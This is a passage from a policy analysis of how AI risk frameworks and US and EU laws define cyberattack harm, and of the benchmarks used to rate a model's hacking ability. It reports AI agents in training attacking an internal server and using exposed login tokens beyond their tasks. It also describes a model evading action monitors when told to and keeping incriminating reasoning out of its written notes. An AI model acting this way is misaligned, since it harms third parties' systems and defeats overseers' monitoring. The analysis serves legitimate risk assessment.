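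Criminal law may not fit such a case well. The offences in the Budapest Convention require intention, but a company can be careless without intending a crime. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. The Record expected the incident to raise questions about liability. A separate category would at least make clear that the developer has to prevent such attacks.

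But blame does not always fall on only the user or only the developer. An outside tester made the mistake in Meta's case, and the Modal customer had left its workspace open to anyone on the internet. A developer may also deserve blame for misuse if it released a dangerous model with weak safeguards. Responsibility is often unclear until someone investigates, so it is a poor basis for deciding which risks to test for in advance.

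Frameworks have more reason to use one category when describing the harm and two when setting safeguards. OpenAI's September approach of one harm with two pathways therefore seems better than putting all unauthorised attacks under loss of control. It would need a test of a model's tendency to launch such attacks alongside the existing tests of its ability, and either result could then lead to stricter controls.

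### A harmless task that ends in a break-in

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to fill in a spreadsheet of suppliers' prices. One supplier keeps its price list behind a login page. The agent finds an employee's password that someone accidentally published, logs in and copies the list. The owner receives the finished spreadsheet and doesn't know how the agent got the figures.

Similar incidents occurred during OpenAI's training in May 2026. One agent had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on files it could not open, so it tried unsuccessfully to attack an internal server to get internet access. Another agent needed a missing protein database and used someone's exposed Hugging Face login token to look for it. Both tasks were harmless training exercises, not customer requests.

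The definitions differ in how they treat the shop owner's case. It doesn't fit the 2023 wording easily, because the owner used the model for bookkeeping. The 2025 thresholds would not help much either, because logging in with a published password takes so little skill that a model far below High could do it. Under the governance framework, copying the price list might count as theft and therefore as loss of control, although the harm is tiny. OpenAI's second pathway describes the cause best, because it includes unauthorised actions by models that customers are using.

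Most safeguards against misuse would fail here because the owner would pass an identity check and the request contains nothing to refuse. Monitoring the agent's actions could work, and OpenAI does this whenever customers use Astra with tools. OpenAI also monitors Astra's written reasoning, but it found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. A monitor that checks for logins to a stranger's account is therefore safer than one that relies on the agent to mention them in writing.

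Small changes to the example can move it across the boundary between misuse and loss of control.

| What changes | Who wants the break-in | Which pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the owner does not know | Nobody | Unauthorised model action |
| The owner says to get the prices "whatever it takes" | Unclear | Probably unauthorised model action, although the owner was careless |
| The agent asks to use the password, and the owner agrees | The owner, at the agent's suggestion | Both |
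| A criminal hides instructions in a web page that the agent reads | A criminal who is not the user | Misuse, with an innocent user |
| The owner describes the job as bookkeeping but hopes for a break-in | The owner | Misuse |

The third case is a problem for OpenAI's monitor, which may ask a ChatGPT user to review a paused action. Review works well if the agent is about to delete the owner's own files, because the owner is entitled to decide. But the owner has no right to let anyone into the supplier's system, so approval would turn an unauthorised model action into misuse, and the supplier would still lose the same data. For an action against a third party, the monitor would have to stop the agent or ask for evidence of the third party's permission.

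## How much harm is required, in company policy and in law

Most breaches of confidentiality, integrity or availability, such as copying a supplier's price list, are too minor for a risk framework to cover. A framework therefore also needs a threshold for the amount of harm. OpenAI has set this threshold at hundreds of billions of dollars in one document and $1 billion in another. Three American states chose $1 billion, and the European Union gave no figure.

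A harm threshold specifies how bad an outcome must be, while a capability threshold specifies what a model must be able to do. A developer that uses both has to explain how the capability could lead to the harm. That explanation is hard to check because it depends on what criminals and defenders do, as well as on the model.

### OpenAI's threshold for severe harm

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The 2023 version had the same financial figure but referred only to "many" people. OpenAI called this a high bar. It wanted the most severe risks to get attention in proportion to their size, and said its other safety work also deals with smaller harms.

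On a plain reading, "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion. If an average intrusion cost its victim $500,000, attackers would need 400,000 intrusions to do that much damage.

Deaths from a cyberattack would be harder to count than financial losses. Suppose an attack shut down the computers of 500 hospitals for two weeks, and delayed treatment killed six patients at each. The total would be 3,000 deaths, enough to meet OpenAI's definition. But the patients would have died of different illnesses in different hospitals, and doctors might disagree about how many would have survived without the attack.

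OpenAI uses this harm threshold to choose which capabilities to track. To rate a model High, its evaluators only have to find that it has the abilities described at that level, since OpenAI has already argued that those abilities could lead to severe harm. They don't have to show that the model itself would cause $200 billion in damage.

### Whether cyberattack meets OpenAI's criteria

Severity is one of the five criteria OpenAI uses to decide which capabilities to track. A cyberattack meets two of the other criteria, "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable", less easily than a new biological weapon would.

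A ransomware attack on one hospital is not net new, because criminals were already locking hospitals' files in 2021, OpenAI's baseline year. However, OpenAI also counts an outcome as new if it would have been impossible before at that scale, for that attacker or at that cost. An attack by two students on 300 hospitals in one night could therefore qualify, even if they used only old techniques.

This makes the criterion easy to meet, because almost any attack is new if one describes the attacker and the cost precisely enough. The criterion still excludes attacks to which AI adds nothing, such as one that the same intelligence agency could have carried out in 2021 at the same cost. The 2021 baseline also prevents developers from arguing that a danger is no longer new because last year's AI models already made it possible.

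An attack that cuts off a city's electricity does instantaneous harm. The theft of a country's military secrets may do no damage for years, but it could count as irremediable because their secrecy can't be restored.

A long series of ordinary intrusions is harder to fit under a standard that requires severe harm to be instantaneous or irremediable. Each victim is harmed immediately, but the total harm grows slowly. Defenders can install fixes between attacks, and a developer that notices the misuse can withdraw the model. If the harm is severe only in total, it is neither instantaneous nor clearly irremediable.

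This causes a problem for OpenAI's own High level, which describes the danger as a greater volume of existing kinds of attack. OpenAI could reply that automation might compress a year's attacks into a week, too quickly for anyone to respond. That would satisfy the criterion, but it is a narrower threat than the one OpenAI describes.

No known cyberattack has cost $200 billion, so the case for tracking the category also depends on a harm that has not happened yet. OpenAI says new risks may need significant safeguards even if the harm has never occurred.

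### The lower figure in OpenAI's legal framework

OpenAI's 2026 Frontier Governance Framework sets a much lower harm threshold than its Preparedness Framework. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. The financial threshold is at least 200 times lower. OpenAI says the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently because the governance framework has to satisfy the law.

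A lower harm threshold brings more outcomes within a policy, but does not by itself make the policy stricter. The Preparedness Framework has the stronger duties despite its higher threshold, including the promise to halt development at Critical.

OpenAI defines systemic risk as foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, "including" those that reach the two figures. Taken literally, this definition can also cover severe harms that reach neither figure, so $1 billion is not a strict minimum.

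### California's definition

OpenAI took the two figures from California. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), also called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

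- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A cyberattack therefore counts under the second item only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. Expert-level help from the model is enough for a weapon but not for a cyberattack. If a criminal got an exploit from a model and used it himself to cause $5 billion in damage, the attack would not clearly fit any of the three items.

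Under this condition, the law can also cover attacks that someone requested. A criminal who tells an agent to shut down a hospital network and then leaves it unattended has requested the attack but isn't supervising it. Cases with partial supervision are harder to classify. In the 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic reported, people spent minutes reviewing hours of Claude's work, but they approved the main steps. The law doesn't specify how much review is "meaningful", and it doesn't define "cyberattack".

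California's definition covers much less human-directed hacking than OpenAI's thresholds do. The narrow wording is surprising, because the legislature's findings mention "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the dangers that could come from malicious use or malfunction. The legislature may have limited the definition because ordinary hacking help is hard to separate from legitimate security work.

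It is also wider than OpenAI's cyber category because theft includes "theft by false pretense", which means getting property by deception. A model that ran a huge investment scam without supervision could therefore create a catastrophic risk even if it never broke into a computer.

Several other rules affect how to count the harm:

- Property can be tangible or intangible, so stolen designs or data could count.
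- A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count. If a break-in destroyed $200 million of equipment and investors then wiped $3 billion off the victim's market value, the loss would be $200 million.
- Information that a model provides does not count if people could get it in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this kind.

The exception for public information matters less for cyberattacks than for weapons, because a model that uses a published exploit on 10,000 computers is doing more than providing information.

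### What the harm threshold does in California

California requires the largest developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but it does not ban models that pose such risks. Each developer must set its own thresholds for the capabilities that could lead to a catastrophe as the state defines it.

A large developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This gives some legal force to promises that used to be voluntary, but it also gives developers a reason to keep those promises vague, because it is much easier to prove that a company missed a deadline than that it misjudged whether a target was "reasonably hardened".

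Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. Most kinds require actual harm. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model, for example, count only if they result in death or bodily injury. But a model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts even if no harm results, provided the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

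Of these rules, only the one about deception might apply to the July break-in at Hugging Face, because there were no reported injuries and no sign of a billion-dollar loss. It is debatable whether agents that escape through flaws in a server are deceiving anyone. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would cover such cases more clearly. According to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*, three of the bill's four kinds of critical safety incident require no harm, and one of these is any loss of control of a model.

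### New York and Illinois

TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* describes an earlier version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that covered "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. An earlier version of California's bill also referred to more than 100 deaths, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Both states later lowered the number of people to more than 50 but kept the financial figure at about $1 billion.

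The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* replaced New York's definition with California's, almost word for word. As in California, a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. New York gives developers less time than California does to report an incident: 72 hours from when they determine or have good reason to believe that it happened. Repeated violations can cost up to $3 million each.

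Illinois followed with SB 315. Its definition is virtually identical to those of California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York and Illinois largely copied California, so the three laws are not independent judgements that $1 billion is the right figure.

### The European Union's definition

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) helps developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models comply with the EU's AI Act. It defines "cyber offence" as risks from "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", and OpenAI's governance framework later used nearly the same definition.

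"Enabling" in the EU's definition covers a model that helps a human attacker as well as one that attacks by itself. The definition would clearly cover the attack by the criminal who used a model's exploit to cause $5 billion in damage, if that attack was sophisticated.

The code's definition uses the term "large-scale" but doesn't specify a number of deaths or amount of money. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk also requires a significant impact on the EU market that can spread widely. Developers also consider whether the harm could happen quickly, set off other harms, be hard to reverse, or result from the actions of only a few people. An attack on a cloud provider used by thousands of companies would meet all four descriptions, even if nobody could estimate the loss in advance.

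The code sets no fixed limit for damage, so an attack that causes $990 million in damage isn't excluded for falling just below one. But this gives developers more freedom to disagree about which attacks are large enough to count, and the code lets them set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

Developers who follow the code cannot leave out cyber offence, because it is one of four specified risks, alongside weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The code's list of possible causes includes a model's "lawlessness", meaning acting without reasonable regard for legal duties or other people's rights. A developer can therefore consider a model's tendency to break into systems as well as its ability to do so.

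### The revoked US order of 2023

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI defined "dual-use foundation models" by their capabilities. The term covered large general models that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. One example was enabling powerful offensive cyber operations by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets.

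The order set no minimum loss and did not require the model to act alone. A model could qualify even if its developer had added safeguards. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The definition's emphasis on automated discovery and exploitation resembles the High threshold that OpenAI published three months later.

### What is in force in December 2026

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Alston & Bird. The other two state laws, New York's amended law and Illinois's, are due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

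The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models were already in force when Latham & Watkins published *EU AI Act* in September 2025. The code itself is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains, so a developer may show in another way that it complies with the AI Act.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Which cyberattacks count | Amount of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
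| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary guide to binding duties | Large-scale, sophisticated attacks that a model enables | No figure |
| California, SB 53 | In force | Attacks by a model without meaningful human oversight | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property losses, in a single incident |
| New York, amended RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California |
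| Illinois, SB 315 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California |
| US executive order of 2023 | Revoked | Powerful operations that a model enables through automated discovery and exploitation | No figure |

These rules apply to few companies. *AI Act Documents*, on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, records that the drafters of the EU code's safety chapter assumed only about five to fifteen developers would have to manage systemic risks. The American laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports a projection that the number of such models will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The state laws can apply to developers based anywhere if people in those states can use their models.

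Crowell & Moring also mentions a newer federal executive order that sets up a voluntary system for frontier models. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides how much training computation qualifies a model for the system.

### When many small attacks add up

Suppose attackers use a model to break into 2,000 companies and each loses $500,000, for a total of exactly $1 billion. California's law requires more than $1 billion, so one more victim would take the total over the threshold. It is harder to say whether 2,001 intrusions can be a single incident.

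The American laws don't define "single incident". If each intrusion is a separate incident, the largest loss is $500,000, far below the threshold. If the whole campaign is one incident, the loss is large enough. The answer should probably depend on how closely the intrusions are connected:

- If one self-spreading program hits all 2,001 companies in a day, this is almost certainly a single incident.
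- If one gang sets agents to work on a list of 2,001 companies for six months, the case is arguable. The attacks have the same operator, model and purpose, but they happen at different times and may use different flaws.
- If 2,001 unrelated criminals each attack one company, this is hard to call a single incident, even if they all use the same model.

Courts must interpret California's law liberally, in line with its purposes, which supports a fairly broad reading. A gang should not escape the definition by spreading its attacks over several months. But if using the same model were enough to connect all 2,001 criminals, the word "single" would exclude almost nothing.

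The unrelated criminals may still be the most realistic danger. A model that removes the shortage of skilled attackers would probably increase the number of separate attacks, and OpenAI's High threshold describes this. Together, the attacks could cause many billions of dollars in losses a year without any single incident coming close to $1 billion, so a developer that looked only for single disasters would miss them.

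Legislators have a reasonable argument for giving priority to large incidents. It is easier to investigate one disaster than to work out how much of a country's yearly cybercrime resulted from one model. Police and insurers already deal with ordinary intrusions, but a single enormous attack could overwhelm them. However, this argument doesn't show that many small incidents are less harmful.

OpenAI's 2025 definition of severe harm doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident, so losses from separate intrusions could in principle be counted together. But 2,001 intrusions would cause only about $1 billion in losses, or 0.5% of $200 billion. The EU's definition is probably the easiest for such a campaign to meet. An attack on 2,001 companies is large-scale, so the main question is whether it is sophisticated.

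### NotPetya

The NotPetya attack of June 2017 shows how these thresholds apply to a real disaster. Russian military hackers planted a destructive program in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread by itself to companies around the world and made their files unusable. Tom Bossert, a former White House homeland security adviser, confirmed to Wired in 2018 that the US government had estimated the damage at more than $10 billion.

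No AI model was involved, so the table shows whether the same attack would qualify if the hackers had used one to write the program.

| Standard | Would NotPetya qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | No, on the estimated loss | $10 billion is 5% of $200 billion |
| OpenAI's governance framework (2026) | Yes | The loss is about ten times the figure, from one incident |
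| California, New York and Illinois | Probably not | The loss is large enough, but people directed the model |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | The attack was large-scale and sophisticated |
| xAI's framework (2025) | Probably | The loss exceeds $1 billion, and some victims ran critical infrastructure |
| Google DeepMind's framework (2026) | Uncertain | "Severe scale" has no figure |

The state laws also count only damage to or loss of property. Some of NotPetya's cost came from interrupted business, and it is unclear whether a shipping company's lost bookings are lost property. But even a fifth of the estimated loss would be $2 billion. The condition about human oversight matters much more. NotPetya spread without supervision once released, but it was an ordinary program, and the model would only have helped people write it.

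OpenAI's 2025 threshold for harm is far above what past cyberattacks have caused. It would exclude NotPetya, one of the most expensive on record. OpenAI might well still rate a model able to produce another NotPetya as High.

### Basing a threshold on estimated risk

A developer could deal with both many small attacks and rare disasters by estimating the total harm a model is likely to add. For one type of attack, the calculation is:

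expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × success rate × loss per success

The developer calculates this twice, with and without the model, and subtracts one result from the other. The table uses invented figures.

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 10 | 20 |
| Success rate | 5% | 8% |
| Loss per success | $500,000 | $500,000 |
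| Expected yearly loss | $250 million | $1.2 billion |

The model adds $950 million a year to the loss. None of the changes is enormous, but together they multiply the loss by 4.8. A test that measured only the success rate would find a 60% increase and miss most of the added harm.

Errors in the estimates also multiply. Suppose the estimated growth in attackers, attempts and success rate could each be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. The model would add only about $106 million if all three estimates were too high, but $3.8 billion if all three were too low, so the same evidence could put it well below or well above a $1 billion limit.

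Better defences can also change the answer. If defenders used the same model to find and fix flaws, the success rate might fall to 3%. The yearly loss with the model would then be $450 million, only $200 million more than without it, even with more attackers making more attempts. Testing a model on its own cannot show which outcome is more likely.

SaferAI, a French non-profit, published nine similar cyber risk models in 2025. Its researchers divided each attack into steps and estimated how AI would affect the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the resulting harm. They asked human experts, and language models acting as experts, to relate these factors to scores on two hacking tests. They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks values from the range of estimates to produce a range of possible losses.

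The range is better than the word "severe" because it shows how much the experts disagree. But it can't reveal a mistake they all share, and language models trained on similar material may share many. The link between a test score and the number of criminals who will use a model is also a judgement. A precise-looking result may therefore depend mostly on untested assumptions.

OpenAI similarly says that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyber offence, and that its tiers include risk estimates. But the published tiers contain no probabilities or amounts of money, so outsiders cannot check how OpenAI gets from a model's abilities to an expected loss.

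The state laws also don't specify a probability. They refer to a "foreseeable and material" risk, so a developer has to decide whether a 1% yearly chance of a $2 billion attack is material. The expected loss at that probability is $20 million a year, compared with $800 million at 40%.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have criticised cyber thresholds that rely only on capability tests, and proposed using Bayesian networks to set thresholds. A Bayesian network is a diagram of connected factors, such as an attacker's skill and the chance that a victim opens a harmful message, with a probability for each connection. When new evidence changes one probability, the others change with it. The researchers illustrated the method with phishing, a sensible place to start because it is common and companies already measure how often their staff fall for it. There is much less data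 for an unprecedented attack on a power grid, where the estimates would matter most.

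## What cyber tests show about the thresholds

To estimate a model's risk, a developer first has to find out what the model can do. OpenAI cannot test its Critical threshold directly, because that would mean letting a model attack real banks and power companies. Evaluators instead use proxies, smaller tasks that should become easier for a model as it approaches the threshold.

According to OpenAI's governance framework, a score below the cutoff for a proxy can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a score above it does not prove that the model has. OpenAI therefore makes what it calls a "holistic judgment", which also considers the quality of the tests.

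Outsiders can check this process only if they know the cutoff. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, gives a cutoff of 31% for a test of virology troubleshooting. That is roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile achieves, and Astra scored 56%. The card's discussion of cyber tests gives no cutoffs, so readers can see that Astra did better than earlier models but can't compare its scores with a cutoff.

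### Capture-the-flag tasks

Capture-the-flag tasks are easy to score because the model either finds a hidden string or doesn't. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 solved 27% of these tasks in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76% in November.

This was a large rise in three months, but the tasks are much simpler than the attacks that the thresholds describe. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) points out that benchmarks of this kind use invented flaws planted in fairly small programs. The model also starts with the information that a flaw exists, whereas a real attacker may search for weeks in software that has no flaw worth exploiting.

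When OpenAI published the two scores, it described a High model as one that could develop working remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or meaningfully assist with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. A model could solve three quarters of the puzzles and still be unable to do either. OpenAI first treated a model as High the following February, with GPT-5.3-Codex.

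OpenAI had retired its capture-the-flag set by the time it tested Astra, because models were solving too many of its challenges for the score to be informative. It retired CVE-Bench, a test based on known flaws in web applications, for the same reason.

The format is still useful with harder challenges. OpenAI's new Sandbox Bench has 22 challenges with hidden flags, and all but one depend on a real, previously unknown flaw (a zero-day). The targets resemble software that OpenAI uses in its own systems, such as programs that read files or filter outgoing traffic. Astra solved ten challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one. This is evidence that Astra can find and exploit zero-days, but OpenAI notes that it does not rely on these programs alone for security, so a model that broke one would still have to get through further layers of protection.

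### Exploit-development benchmarks

An exploit-development benchmark tests whether a model can write a working exploit for a known flaw, so it doesn't measure the model's ability to find flaws. OpenAI used two of these benchmarks to assess Astra, and they differ in ways that affect the scores.

ExploitGym, the benchmark that OpenAI's agents were working on when they broke into Hugging Face, originally had 898 tasks based on real flaws. Of these, 520 were in ordinary programs, 193 in the Linux kernel and 185 in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model has to run code with privileges it should not have and retrieve a flag to prove it. A second AI agent then checks that the model used the intended flaw rather than a shortcut.

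*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) covers only V8 but measures partial progress. It divides an attack into 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to crashing the program, controlling some of its memory, and finally running any code the attacker likes. Software checks each capability, for example by hiding a random number in memory and testing whether the exploit can read it.

| | ExploitGym | ExploitBench |
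|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 898 originally, 869 in OpenAI's tests of Astra | 41, all in V8 |
| What the model receives | A description and an input that triggers the flaw | A description and the fix, but no triggering input |
| Standard defences | Testers can switch them on or off; off in the main published results | On |
| Credit for partial progress | None | Yes |
| Limit on each attempt | Two hours originally; OpenAI limits tokens instead | 300 turns, each a round of reasoning and one action |

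In the original ExploitGym study, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks (17%) and GPT-5.5 solved 120 (13%). OpenAI's later models did better under OpenAI's own conditions. The Russian news site The Insider reports scores of 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber, 42.4% for Astra and 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber. If all three attempted the 869-task version, they solved about 280, 370 and 420 tasks. The highest possible score is probably well below 100%, because OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the original tasks.

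OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Cyber High and the other two Critical, so the boundary lies between the models that scored 32.1% and 42.4%. But the threshold doesn't specify an ExploitGym score. Success with defences off is also weak evidence of success against hardened targets. Wang and colleagues found that models succeeded much less often with defences on, though they still succeeded sometimes.

OpenAI considers ExploitBench the harder exploitation task because V8's own sandbox stays on and the model receives less information. Lee and Brumley published it in May 2026 after testing eight publicly available models, which could usually reach the faulty code and often crash the program. Of these, only GPT-5.5 got past V8's sandbox, and on only one flaw. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 of the 41 flaws. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), a later study of how to get the most out of such agents, reports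 separately how often a model gets past this sandbox because many models had stalled there.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, far above its 42.4% on the supposedly easier ExploitGym. Scoring explains part of the difference. OpenAI gave Astra five attempts at each ExploitBench flaw and awarded full marks if any attempt ran code. If a model succeeds in a fraction *p* of independent attempts, its chance of at least one success is:

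1 − (1 − p)⁵

A model that succeeds on only half its attempts would therefore get full marks on about 97% of the flaws. Scoring this way is a fair measure of what a model can do, and an attacker who develops an exploit in private can also try five times. But a high score doesn't show that the model is reliable enough for a live attack, in which a failed attempt may alert the victim.

Both benchmarks also supply the target's source code, which an attacker often lacks. OpenAI added SRE-Bench to test models without it. The model receives 262 programs compiled from 19 privately written ones, which Astra is unlikely to have seen in training, and has to work out how they function. Astra fully solved 99.2% in the best of four attempts, compared with 68.7% for Sol. However, SRE-Bench tests only whether a model can understand a program, which is preparation for attacking it.

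A model may score low because it refused the tasks. On another test, RemoteExploitBench, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks. Astra completed none, even with Daybreak Blue access, because it refused them all, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). Astra's score therefore doesn't show whether it had the skill to complete them.

### Cyber ranges

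A cyber range is a simulated network on which a model can try a whole attack. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tells the model which simulated networks to attack and asks it to retrieve a flag. Because the model has to find its own way from one machine to the next, a range resembles the end-to-end operations in OpenAI's thresholds more closely than an exploit benchmark does.

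Long attacks are difficult because each step is another chance to fail. One of the institute's ranges has 32 steps. If a model had a 95% chance of completing each step and could not recover from a failure, it would finish 0.95³², or 19%, of its attempts. At 99% per step, it would finish 72%. A small improvement in reliability can therefore make a model much more dangerous, and so can the ability to recover from a mistake and try another route.

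The security company Irregular tested Astra on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten multi-stage attacks that require planning and recovery from failures. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59% for Astra and 27% for Sol. Astra completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once. This is good evidence that Astra can link the stages of an attack, though Irregular ran the scenarios in isolated environments rather than on a working company's network.

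A real company may have staff who notice the intruder, disconnect a machine or change passwords during the attack. Irregular measures the ability to avoid detection separately. Astra succeeded in 52% of these evasion tasks, and its predecessor, Sol, in 51%. Astra improved more at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, succeeding in 100% of attempts compared with Sol's 85%. A high score on an undefended range could therefore exaggerate what Astra would achieve against an alert security team.

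A range also needs a secure boundary. In UK AISI's tests the agents had open internet access, and OpenAI reports that Sol, while looking for a way into the range, used a login token that another developer's agent had left in public. If such a shortcut works, capturing the flag no longer shows that the model could have completed the intended attack.

### Expert-led assessment

Experts can test a model on real software with no planted flaws. This test most closely matches the zero-day part of the Critical threshold, but it is slow and expensive, so experts can examine only a few targets.

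OpenAI's experts chose a widely used browser and an operating system for Astra. They gave it a goal, the source code, working copies of the software and common research tools. Astra could also search the web and run up to 64 subagents, which are copies that work on parts of the problem. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they could not suggest ideas or steer the research. This rule matters because human researchers normally tell a model where to look and stop it from pursuing dead ends.

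Irregular's FrontierCyber tests more targets. It has 226 challenges on current software and hardware, each with a goal that Irregular can verify. Some require the model to find a new flaw, while others allow it to use a known one. Astra solved 86 challenges (38%) and Sol solved 34 (15%).

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
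| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (seven challenges) | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so Irregular's predictions of difficulty did not match the models' results. Evaluators should be careful about using such labels to decide whether a target is "hardened".

### The evidence for Astra's Critical rating

A model reaches Critical if it can either develop zero-day exploits in "many hardened" critical systems "without human intervention" or carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

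OpenAI cited Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which the model achieved even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. The score means Astra ran its own code at least once in each of the 41 tasks. But the flaws were public and Astra had access to the fixes, so this is evidence of skill at building exploits, not at finding zero-days.

OpenAI also suspected contamination, meaning that Astra had learned about these old flaws in training. In one task, Astra received the description and fix for a flaw, CVE-2023-6702, but failed to exploit it. It then recalled a different flaw, CVE-2024-0517, and used it to run code. Either flaw would serve an attacker, but a test of whether Astra can work out a new exploit should not count recalling an old one as success.

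To reduce this problem, OpenAI built a version of the test with 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ends. OpenAI reported that Astra ran code much more often than Sol. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release, gives Astra's score as 39.0% and argues that the original test no longer measures ability once a model reaches 100%.

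The fall from 100% to 39% does not show how much contamination mattered, because the scoring may differ. OpenAI describes the newer results as code-execution rates. If 39% is the average for a single attempt, the best-of-five method could raise it to at most 1 − 0.61⁵, or about 92%. That limit assumes that all the flaws were equally difficult and the attempts independent. The real figure would be lower, since all five attempts may fail on a very hard flaw. Contamination could therefore explain much of the gap or only a fairly small part of it.

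In the newer test, Astra also discovered two zero-days and used them in its exploits, which gave OpenAI evidence it had not planned to collect. This directly supports part of the first clause, although a test of one JavaScript engine can't show that Astra could do the same in many systems.

The browser assessment is stronger evidence. Astra found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack. When someone opened a file, the attack escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then discovered that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours.

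This request does little to weaken the case that Astra worked by itself, because the experts gave no technical help and an attacker could make the same request in one sentence. A strict reader could still call it human intervention.

Astra took 12 hours to find several flaws in the operating system and build an exploit that gave an ordinary account full control of the computer. This attack is less useful to an outsider, who must first get an account on the computer. An attacker could use it after breaking in through the browser, but OpenAI did not report that Astra combined the two attacks.

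| Evidence | First clause: zero-days in many hardened critical systems | Second clause: a novel attack from a general goal |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Shows that Astra can build exploits, but from known flaws | No direct support |
| 20 newer V8 flaws | Reduces the contamination worry; two zero-days | No direct support |
| Sandbox Bench | Zero-days in several programs, but not clearly hardened or critical ones | No direct support |
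| Browser attack | Strong support, from one system | Partial: Astra planned the exploit itself but did not attack an organisation |
| Operating-system attack | Strong support, from one system | Partial, for the same reason |
| FrontierCyber | Zero-days in browsers, phones and databases, but no fully hardened target | Little support |
| CyScenarioBench | Little support | Multi-stage attacks, but no evidence that the targets were hardened or the strategies new |

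There is a much stronger case that Astra met the first clause than the second. OpenAI did not specify which one Astra met, but its summary closely follows the first, referring to unknown flaws in "many well-protected systems". Whether Astra met the first clause depends largely on what "hardened" and "many" mean.

Irregular found no successful attacks against "fully hardened targets", while OpenAI describes the browser and operating system as hardened. These findings need not conflict. Irregular's browser test had one of the browser's sandboxes switched off, so Astra's success there was not a complete break-in. OpenAI's final test used the official release, and OpenAI may also have given Astra more time and computing power. But the evaluators share no definition of "hardened", so one may use the word for a target that another would call "fully hardened" or only "reasonably hardened".

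The threshold's word "many" is harder to justify. In its expert-led tests, OpenAI reported complete attacks on two systems, a browser and an operating system. Irregular's results widen the range of targets, but some of those targets had weaker protection. Successful attacks on two browsers and two operating systems would have been better evidence, because a single success may depend on an unusually helpful flaw.

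OpenAI's rating of GPT-5.6 Cyber shows how much judgement is involved in applying the thresholds. OpenAI used the model to find two zero-days that together allowed code to escape V8's sandbox, a chain of flaws that gave an app extra privileges on a popular phone operating system, and a way to run code remotely on a popular database. The model also found over 400 kernel flaws that could give an attacker extra privileges. Although these flaws span four kinds of widely used software, OpenAI rated the model High, explaining only that its improvement over Sol was not large enough for Critical.

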